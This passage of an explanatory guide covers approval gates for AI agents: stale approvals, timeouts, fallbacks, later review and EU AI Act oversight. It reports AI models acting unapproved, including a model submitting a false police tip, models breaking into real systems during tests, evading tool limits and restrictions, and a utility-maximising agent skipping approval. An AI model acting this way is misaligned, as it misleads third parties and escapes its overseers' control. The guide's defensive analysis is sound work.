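4. If everything still holds, execute the action. If the action is still right but a condition falls outside what the person approved, ask again. If the action itself is no longer right, replan.

The harness has to finish all of this before it runs the stored call.

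On Monday the harness finds three problems. It can replace the expired token without a new decision from the approver, as long as the agent still has permission to use the database. The closed window is more serious, because the approval was for a run on Saturday night. If nothing else had changed, the harness would ask whether to run the same script next Saturday.

The changed table rules that out. Suppose the colleague replaced the customers' name column with separate columns for first and last names, but the script still expects a single name column. The agent then has to write a new script and request approval for it. When the checks point to different responses, the harness should follow the most cautious one.

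Comparing values can miss a change that someone has reversed. If a colleague deletes a column on Saturday and adds it back empty on Sunday, the layout is the same as on Friday but the data is gone. Where such history matters, Jurkovikj's draft recommends including a revision number, which keeps rising even if the layout returns to what it was.

The harness should repeat the important checks immediately before the script starts and lock the table while they run. The checks take only a few seconds, so the lock hardly disrupts anyone.

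### Why a new plan needs a new approval

Monday's approval was for one particular script, so it doesn't extend to the revised one, even though the purpose is the same and the approver clearly wants the migration. The new script might combine the first and last names correctly, or it might drop middle names and then delete the original columns, and we can't tell from Monday's approval which of these the approver would accept.

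GitHub's loophole for local merges had the same flaw, because a reviewer could approve one version of the code and a different version could be merged. HashiCorp warns of a similar problem in its hosted service, where some previews can't be applied directly. Terraform makes a new plan for the real run, and if the infrastructure has changed since the preview, it may make changes that nobody has reviewed. HashiCorp's *Core Terraform Workflow Overview* therefore describes teams discussing the new plan before they apply it, even after reviewing an earlier one.

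An agent could also keep the old script and update the approval record to match the new table. Jurkovikj forbids the equivalent on the web. A program that receives error 412 must not copy the current tag into its request and resend it without first checking what changed and whether its own change still makes sense.

The new request can be much quicker to review than the original because the harness can show the approver how the two scripts differ and which change to the table made the new script necessary.

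### When approvals keep lapsing

Asking for approval again starts another wait, during which something else may change. Bazarova's support page for the deployment tool Gearset, *Why are my reviews being dismissed in my pipeline*, describes teams that approve several pull requests and merge one, after which GitHub cancels the approvals of the others. With five pull requests, a team that approves everything again after each merge needs 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15 approvals. HashiCorp recommends keeping only one plan awaiting approval at a time, which would reduce this to five, but each plan would then have to wait for the one before it.

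The loop gets much worse as answers get slower. Suppose that any relevant change voids the approval, that such changes happen at random 0.05 times an hour on average, and that every answer takes t hours. This is the same rate as for the five facts in the earlier model, so the chance that a request succeeds is exp(−0.05t). If a request succeeds one time in four, the agent needs four requests on average. In general:

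expected number of requests = 1 / exp(−0.05t) = exp(0.05t)

| Time to answer | Chance that the approval is still valid | Average number of requests | Average total wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95% | 1.05 | About 1 hour |
| 16 hours | 45% | 2.2 | 36 hours |
| 64 hours | 4% | 24.5 | 1,570 hours, or 65 days |

Quadrupling the answer time from 16 to 64 hours makes the total wait 44 times as long. The harness could save some of this time by withdrawing a request as soon as something changes and sending a new one. If the approver still needed 64 hours to answer each new request, the total wait would fall to about 470 hours, or 20 days, but the approver would still receive an average of 24.5 requests.

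An approver asked the same question 24 times would probably start to answer faster, cancel the migration, or click "approve" without reading. The last is the most dangerous, because a rule meant to make approvals safer would have led the approver to stop reading the requests.

### Approving a range of conditions

One way to reduce the repetition is to ignore changes that don't matter. Graphite's *dismiss-stale-approvals*, an add-on for GitHub, cancels an approval only if the proposed changes themselves are different, not when only the surrounding code has changed. Jurkovikj's draft similarly lets a server exclude details such as a page's format from what its tags track, although a tag may still change when nothing relevant has. This reduces false alarms, but the rate of 0.05 an hour in the calculation already includes only relevant changes.

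The person can avoid this loop by approving a range of conditions instead of one exact state. For the migration, the approval could read: "Run this script in any maintenance window before 1 December, provided that the columns it uses have the same names and types and there is a backup less than 24 hours old." This approval would remain valid after a missed window, which would have voided an approval for Saturday night only. The change to the name column would rightly have voided it.

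If nine out of ten relevant changes fall within the range, the rate of changes that void the approval drops from 0.05 to 0.005 an hour. When each answer takes 64 hours, this cuts the average number of requests from 24.5 to 1.4 and the average total wait from 65 days to under 4.

A range has to be wide enough to survive ordinary changes but narrow enough that the person would approve everything in it. That is hard to judge in advance. The range above allows new columns in the customer table because the script doesn't use them. But if the script copies customers into a new table and then deletes the old one, anything a colleague stored in a new column will be lost. The translation rule in *Guarded Commits* failed in much the same way, because its conditions sounded reasonable but left out something reviewers cared about.

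The agent will usually have to propose the range, since few approvers will write one themselves. This is risky because people who approve 97% of permission prompts will probably approve a wide range too. Companies could limit the ranges an agent may propose, for example by requiring a new approval after any change to a table that the script deletes from.

The harness can also shorten the time in which a change can void the answer. Friday's request sat unread for nearly all of the 64 hours. If the harness had checked the tables regularly, the agent could have revised the script on Saturday, soon after the colleague's edit, and the approver would have found an up-to-date request on Monday morning. Only changes made after the approver opened it could then void the answer. If the approver takes 10 minutes to decide, an average of 1.01 requests is needed, even with a narrow approval.

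For a table that changes constantly, even this may not be enough. Kung and Robinson had the same problem with "starving" transactions, which failed the check again and again. They solved it by locking the whole database until the transaction finished. A company could similarly forbid changes to the customer table after, say, two lapsed approvals. That would be very disruptive during a 64-hour wait, but reasonable if the approver has agreed to answer within the hour.

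## When should an agent wait, carry on or fall back?

The harness can block an action whose approval has lapsed, but it can't make anyone answer, so if no answer comes, the agent eventually has to stop waiting and do something else. The best time to stop depends on how likely an answer still is, how much it would help and how much harm each hour of waiting does. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe developed a theory of this choice in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2002), after their own office agents had handled it badly.

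### The Electric Elves

The Electric Elves were software agents that served ten people in a research group at the University of Southern California from June to December 2000. Each person had an agent called Friday, which rescheduled meetings, volunteered its user for presentations and ordered lunch. Its hardest decision was what to tell the other attendees when its user might be late for a meeting. The user usually knew the answer but might be out of reach, and everyone in the meeting room lost time while Friday waited for a reply.

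In the first version, Friday learned from its user's past choices which decisions to make alone and which to leave to the user. When it left a decision to the user, it waited for an answer, however long that took. Colleagues came to the meeting room and waited for news while Friday waited for the user to decide.

The researchers then added a time limit. If the user didn't respond within five minutes, Friday decided alone. This helped, but it led to some dramatic failures once the agents ran around the clock. Pynadath's agent wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit forced it to decide. Tambe's agent volunteered him for a presentation he didn't want to give, also after a timeout. It also cancelled his meeting with the division director because it had overgeneralized from a few examples. One agent delayed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

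A time limit is reasonable, but this one let Friday take any action when it ran out, including actions that would do harm if Friday was wrong. Friday could instead have postponed the meeting by 15 minutes and asked again.

### Comparing strategies

Scerri and colleagues describe a strategy as a sequence of three kinds of move. The agent can ask the human (H), act alone (A) or buy time (D), for example by postponing a meeting. Under the five-minute rule, written H(5)A, the agent asks, waits up to five minutes and then acts alone. Under HDHA, it asks, buys time, asks again and only then acts alone.

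To compare strategies, they calculate the expected utility of each one, meaning its average value over everything that might happen. If the agent asks a person and waits, this is:

EU(H) = ∫ P(t) × [EQ(t) − W(t)] dt, for t from 0 to infinity

- **t** is the time since the agent asked.
- **P(t)** is the probability density of an answer at time t, so its integral over a period is the chance that the answer arrives in that period.
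- **EQ(t)** is the expected quality of a decision the person makes at time t. It combines how likely each outcome is with how good or bad that outcome would be.
- **W(t)** is the total cost of having gone without a decision until time t.

The formula takes each possible answer time, subtracts the cost of waiting from the value of the decision, and averages the results. If the agent stops waiting at time T and acts alone, the sum has two parts:

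EU(HA) = ∫ P(t) × [EQ_H(t) − W(t)] dt, for t from 0 to T, plus S(T) × [EQ_A(T) − W(T)]

Here EQ_H is the quality of the human's decisions, EQ_A is the quality of the agent's decisions, and S(T) is the chance that no answer has come by time T.

Buying time lowers the cost of waiting when later hours would cost more than earlier ones. If the agent pays c at time s to postpone a deadline by v hours, the total cost by time t is W(s) + W(t − v) − W(s − v) + c, where W(t) is the cost without the postponement. For example, if the cost of waiting grows with the square of the hours, waiting 6 hours costs 36. Postponing the deadline by 3 hours after hour 4 reduces this to 16 + 9 − 1 = 24, plus c, so buying time is worthwhile if c is less than 12. If every hour costs the same, buying time saves nothing.

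Scerri and colleagues prove that no strategy is best in every situation. They also show that for an agent to eventually stop waiting, the expected harm from further delay must at some point exceed the advantage of the human's decision over the agent's. If the chance of an answer in the next hour never changes and the hourly harm from delay doesn't rise, an agent that was right to ask should wait indefinitely, because its prospects never get worse.

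### What the experiments found

Scerri and colleagues used the formula to predict which strategies would suit the Electric Elves. They assumed that users would take an average of five minutes to answer at their desks and an hour when reachable only by handheld device, and that the penalty for waiting would rise exponentially. The table shows the expected utility of four strategies.

| Situation | Act alone | Ask and wait forever | Ask, then act | Ask, buy time, then act |
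|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, user away from the department | 14.8 | −6 × 10⁷ | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large meeting, user in the office | 14.6 | −7 × 10¹² | 30.74 | 30.65 |
| Large meeting, user away from the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 |

The huge negative numbers come from the assumed exponential penalty, which overstates the harm a late colleague does, but the comparison between the other strategies is still informative. Asking first roughly doubles or triples the value if the user is nearby. For a large meeting with a distant user, asking adds nothing, and buying time makes things worse because it inconveniences many people for an answer that probably won't come soon.

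The deployed version of Friday worked out its strategy with a Markov decision process, a standard method for planning a series of actions whose results are uncertain. Over seven months, the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings without repeating any of the dramatic failures. This is encouraging, but the researchers were among the users and had no comparison group.

They also generated random groups of 3 to 25 possible decision-makers, always including an agent that could answer instantly but less well than the others. In 70% of these cases, the best strategy handed over control more than once. If waiting did very little harm, the best strategy was usually to ask the best decision-maker and wait. If waiting did a lot of harm, the agent should usually give that person a short time to answer and then decide itself. Longer sequences of handovers were mostly useful between these two extremes.

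A simpler program can work about as well if circumstances rarely change. The Electric Elves also ran auctions to choose presenters, and three lines of code with a fixed ask-then-act strategy closed these auctions at nearly the same time as the full planning method. So a company whose approval requests are all similar may need only one well-chosen timeout.

The researchers varied the penalty for postponing a meeting and counted how many of the 2,800 situations in the agent's plan led it to ask the user. The count was highest at intermediate penalties, where the choice was close and the user's opinion was most useful. When the penalty was very low, a wrong postponement did little harm, so the agent didn't need to ask. When it was very high, the agent could be confident that it shouldn't postpone.

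The same pattern appeared when the penalty for keeping colleagues waiting changed, but for a more worrying reason. When the penalty was high, the agent acted alone even though its decisions were poor, because a slow reply risked too large a penalty. It also asked less as the average reply time grew, and never asked if replies were slow enough. An agent that followed this logic at an approval gate would stop asking the approvers who take longest to answer.

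Users of the Electric Elves could prevent this with fixed constraints that forbade an action in certain situations or required the agent to ask. The planning method then looked for the best strategy within those limits. Some users, for example, forbade their agents from moving meetings to lunchtime. Ten such constraints removed 1,180 of 2,760 situations from consideration. An approval gate is a constraint of this kind, so the agent can use the calculation to decide how long to wait, but not to skip the person's approval.

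### When to stop waiting

Suppose an approved action is worth 100, a safe fallback is worth 70, and each hour of waiting subtracts 5. The fallback might be to leave the old customer tables in place for another week. Suppose also that answer times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 4 hours, and that every answer is yes.

The average wait costs 4 × 5 = 20, so waiting is worth 100 − 20 = 80. This is more than 70, so the agent should wait. To see whether a timeout would help, let the agent fall back after T hours. The chance of no answer by then is exp(−T/4), and the average time spent waiting is 4 × (1 − exp(−T/4)) hours. The value is:

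100 − 30 × exp(−T/4) − 20 × (1 − exp(−T/4)) = 80 − 10 × exp(−T/4)

This is 70 if the agent falls back immediately and rises towards 80 as T grows, so waiting at all makes the result worse. With an exponential distribution, someone who hasn't answered after 10 hours will take another 4 hours on average. The agent can't recover the 10 hours it has already waited, so it faces the same choice as at the start.

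Now suppose there is a 20% chance that nobody will ever answer, perhaps because the message went to someone who has left the company. In that case the agent waits until the timeout and then falls back, which is worth 70 − 5T. The overall value is:

0.8 × [80 − 10 × exp(−T/4)] + 0.2 × (70 − 5T) = 78 − 8 × exp(−T/4) − T

The best timeout is where this stops rising. Its slope is 2 × exp(−T/4) − 1, which is zero when exp(−T/4) = 1/2. So T = 4 × ln 2 ≈ 2.77 hours, or about 2 hours 46 minutes.

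| Timeout | Expected value |
|---|---|
| None, fall back immediately | 70.0 |
| 1 hour | 70.8 |
| 2 hours 46 minutes | 71.2 |
| 8 hours | 68.9 |
| 16 hours | 61.9 |
| 64 hours | 14.0 |

A timeout helps here because the longer the approver stays silent, the less likely they are to answer. At the start, there is an 80% chance that the approver will answer eventually. After 2 hours and 46 minutes of silence, that chance has fallen to 67%, because half of the people who were going to answer would have done so by then. At that point, waiting another hour gains about as much on average as it loses. After that, each hour loses more than it is likely to gain.

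The best timeout depends on the chance of no answer. If that chance were 10%, the agent should wait about 6 hours. If it were a third or more, the agent should fall back immediately. A harness can estimate this chance from its records of earlier requests. An estimate that makes the agent wait too long does more damage than one that makes it wait too little. In the table, falling back immediately loses 1.2 points, while waiting all weekend loses 57.

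An agent can reasonably wait longer for an answer if it carries on with independent work in the meantime. If that work reduces the penalty for waiting from 5 to 2 an hour, the best timeout with a 20% chance of no answer rises to about 9 hours and 35 minutes.

An approval that can go stale needs a timeout even if the approver is certain to answer. Suppose that relevant changes happen 0.05 times an hour, as in the earlier examples, and that the harness falls back if it finds one. An answer after t hours then gains an average of 30 × exp(−0.05t) over the fallback. Answers arrive at a rate of one every 4 hours, so waiting gains 7.5 × exp(−0.05t) an hour and loses 5. The hourly gain falls to the hourly loss after about 8 hours, and the agent should then fall back.

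Real answer times also depend on people's working hours, so the chance of an answer in the next hour isn't constant. At 17:00 on Friday, a harness with access to the approver's calendar could predict that an answer was unlikely before Monday. Waiting 64 hours would cost 320, far more than the approval is worth in this example, so the harness should fall back immediately. The best fallback would probably be to ask someone on duty that weekend.

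### What counts as a fallback

As a fallback, the agent can cancel the action, escalate the request to another person with the authority to decide, or take a step that the company can easily undo. For the migration, that step might be copying the tables into a test database. The agent must never take the unapproved action as its fallback.

The formula doesn't by itself prevent the agent from running the migration without approval. In Scerri and colleagues' model, the agent's own decision is one of the options, and its estimated quality determines when the agent uses it. If the agent estimated that running the migration without approval was worth 90, it would follow the formula and do so immediately, since waiting is worth only 80. The approval gate exists because the agent may be wrong about the migration, in which case its estimate of the migration's value is probably wrong too. The harness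 should therefore remove the unapproved action from the options before anyone calculates a timeout.

Escalation starts another wait, which also needs a time limit. Scerri and colleagues note that passing many decisions to one person makes a prompt answer to any of them less likely. If the harness sends every expired request to the same manager, that manager becomes the new bottleneck.

### How often to reconsider the plan

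An agent that waits also has to decide how often to check whether its plan still makes sense. Kinny and Georgeff studied this in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991) with a simulation called Tileworld. Holes appear and disappear on a grid while the agent plans, and the agent scores points by reaching a hole before it vanishes.

A bold agent finished its current plan before making another, while a cautious agent reconsidered after every step. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious agents wasted time reconsidering plans that didn't need revision. Cautious agents tended to do better when the world changed quickly, though less so if planning took a long time. Agents that kept to their plan but reconsidered when something relevant happened, such as when the hole they were heading for disappeared, did better than agents that never reconsidered.

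Replanning only in response to relevant events works well while an approval is pending, because checking for those events costs much less than replanning. The harness can read the table layout every hour for almost nothing, whereas waking the model every hour would cost about $100 over the weekend, at the price given earlier for resuming Claude Fable 5.2 with an expired cache. The harness should therefore do the checking and wake the model only if a precondition changes.

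Tileworld is a poor guide to the moment of execution, though, because a bold agent that heads for a vanished hole loses only a few points. A migration based on stale context could do much more harm, so the final check is necessary even if the world changes slowly.

### Acting first and reviewing later

If a mistake is easy to undo, it may be better to act immediately and have a person review the action afterwards. A rough rule is to act first if:

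chance of a mistake × (cost of undoing it + hourly harm × hours until someone finds it) < cost of waiting for approval

Suppose an agent wants to correct a page on the company's website. Waiting for approval would take 4 hours and cost 5 an hour, or 20 in total. About 3% of such edits contain a mistake, which does 10 worth of harm an hour and costs 50 to undo. If the agent edits first and someone reviews the edit within 4 hours, the expected harm is 0.03 × (50 + 40) = 2.7. That is less than 20, so the agent should act first. If the review comes two months later, after about 1,440 hours, the expected harm is over 430, and the agent should wait for approval.

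The delay can also turn a reversible action into an irreversible one. If a storage service keeps deleted files for 30 days, a deleted file can be recovered on day 29 but not on day 31. A reviewer therefore has to check the action while it can still be undone.

Some reviews take months. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes cases in which Claude models took unintended actions on real websites. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July, it reached a page about an unsolved homicide that had a police tip form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" in the area, although the page contained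 no description.

The Philadelphia police said they had treated the tip as spam and never passed it on for investigation. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic considers the real-world impact of the cases it found minimal, which seems fair for this one, but nobody had planned to rely on a spam filter as a safeguard. If a detective had followed up the tip, deleting it two months later would not have recovered the time spent on it.

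The instructions for this task had forbidden Claude from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive. They didn't forbid submitting forms. A list of prohibited actions works only if its writer thinks of every harmful case in advance. Requiring human approval for everything the agent sent to an outside website would have stopped the tip, but it would also have made the automated test very slow. Using a copy of each page that wasn't connected to the real site would have solved the problem with less delay.

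Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic instead switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". This makes sense under the rule above, because nobody can say that acting first is better than waiting without knowing how long it will take to find a mistake.

The number of records is part of the problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four more serious cases, in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of them. Anthropic found the fourth, from January 2026, only in August, in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, of which a first scan flagged 9.2 million for Claude to examine, and found no other cases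 as severe.

An action left for a person to review later can become one of millions of records, which someone may or may not search. A company that relies on later review should give each action a named reviewer and a deadline. If the deadline passes without a review, the harness should stop taking actions of that kind.

### What silence may mean

An agent that gets no answer doesn't know why. Scerri and colleagues point out that after sending an email, the agent may not even know whether the person has read it. The reason matters because each one calls for a different response:

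| Why nobody has answered | How the harness might find out | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| The message never arrived | The message system reports a failure | Send it another way |
| The approver is away | The calendar shows an absence | Escalate immediately |
| The approver is still deciding | Someone has opened the evidence | Wait, and send one reminder |
| Each approver expects another to answer | Several people have opened it | Assign it to one person |
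| The approver means no but hasn't said so | It usually can't | Leave the action undone |

The harness should keep holding the action in all five cases, so safety doesn't depend on identifying the reason, which only helps in getting an answer sooner. The request should also include what will happen if nobody answers, for example: "If nobody decides by 20:00, the old tables stay in place and the weekend engineer gets this request."

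Some companies may prefer the opposite default, where an action runs unless someone objects within an hour. This can be sensible for small, reversible actions, but it amounts to reviewing the action afterwards, with a short chance to object first. The action will run even if the approver is asleep, so the log should record "no objection" rather than "approved".

An unanswered request also puts pressure on the agent, which still has a task to finish. In two of the four kinds of behaviour in Anthropic's October report, Claude worked around an obstacle. It got past restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and it used link-shortening services to avoid the limits of its own web tool. No approver was involved, but an agent that tries to get around a restriction may do the same with an unanswered request.

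Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published on 14 September 2026, requires a blocked model to fail its task rather than work around the rules, and to accept being shut down, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Under this rule, the agent running the migration would report on Monday that the script had not run, instead of looking for another password on Saturday night.

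The draft covers Microsoft's in-house models (Gibson, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, 2026), and the company intends it to guide development from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). When Microsoft published the draft, it had not yet used it in training, so there is no evidence of how well models follow it. Even a model trained to follow it needs a gate in the harness, since the model can still break the rules.

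Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

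The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it that year through an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law covers.

Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, and it sets no limit on how long a system may wait for approval. Its strictest approval rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, where in most cases two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. An agent that reorganises a customer database would probably not count as high-risk. An agent that screens job applicants would, and its provider could choose between approval beforehand and review afterwards, as long as the oversight is effective. An employer that discovers two months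 later that an applicant was wrongly rejected can formally reverse the decision, but someone else may already have the job.

The requirement for a safe state is also useful for agents outside the law's scope. If someone presses stop while the migration is copying customers from one table to another, halting immediately could leave half of them in each table. The developer has to decide in advance where the run can safely stop, and those points are also good places for the agent to wait for approval.
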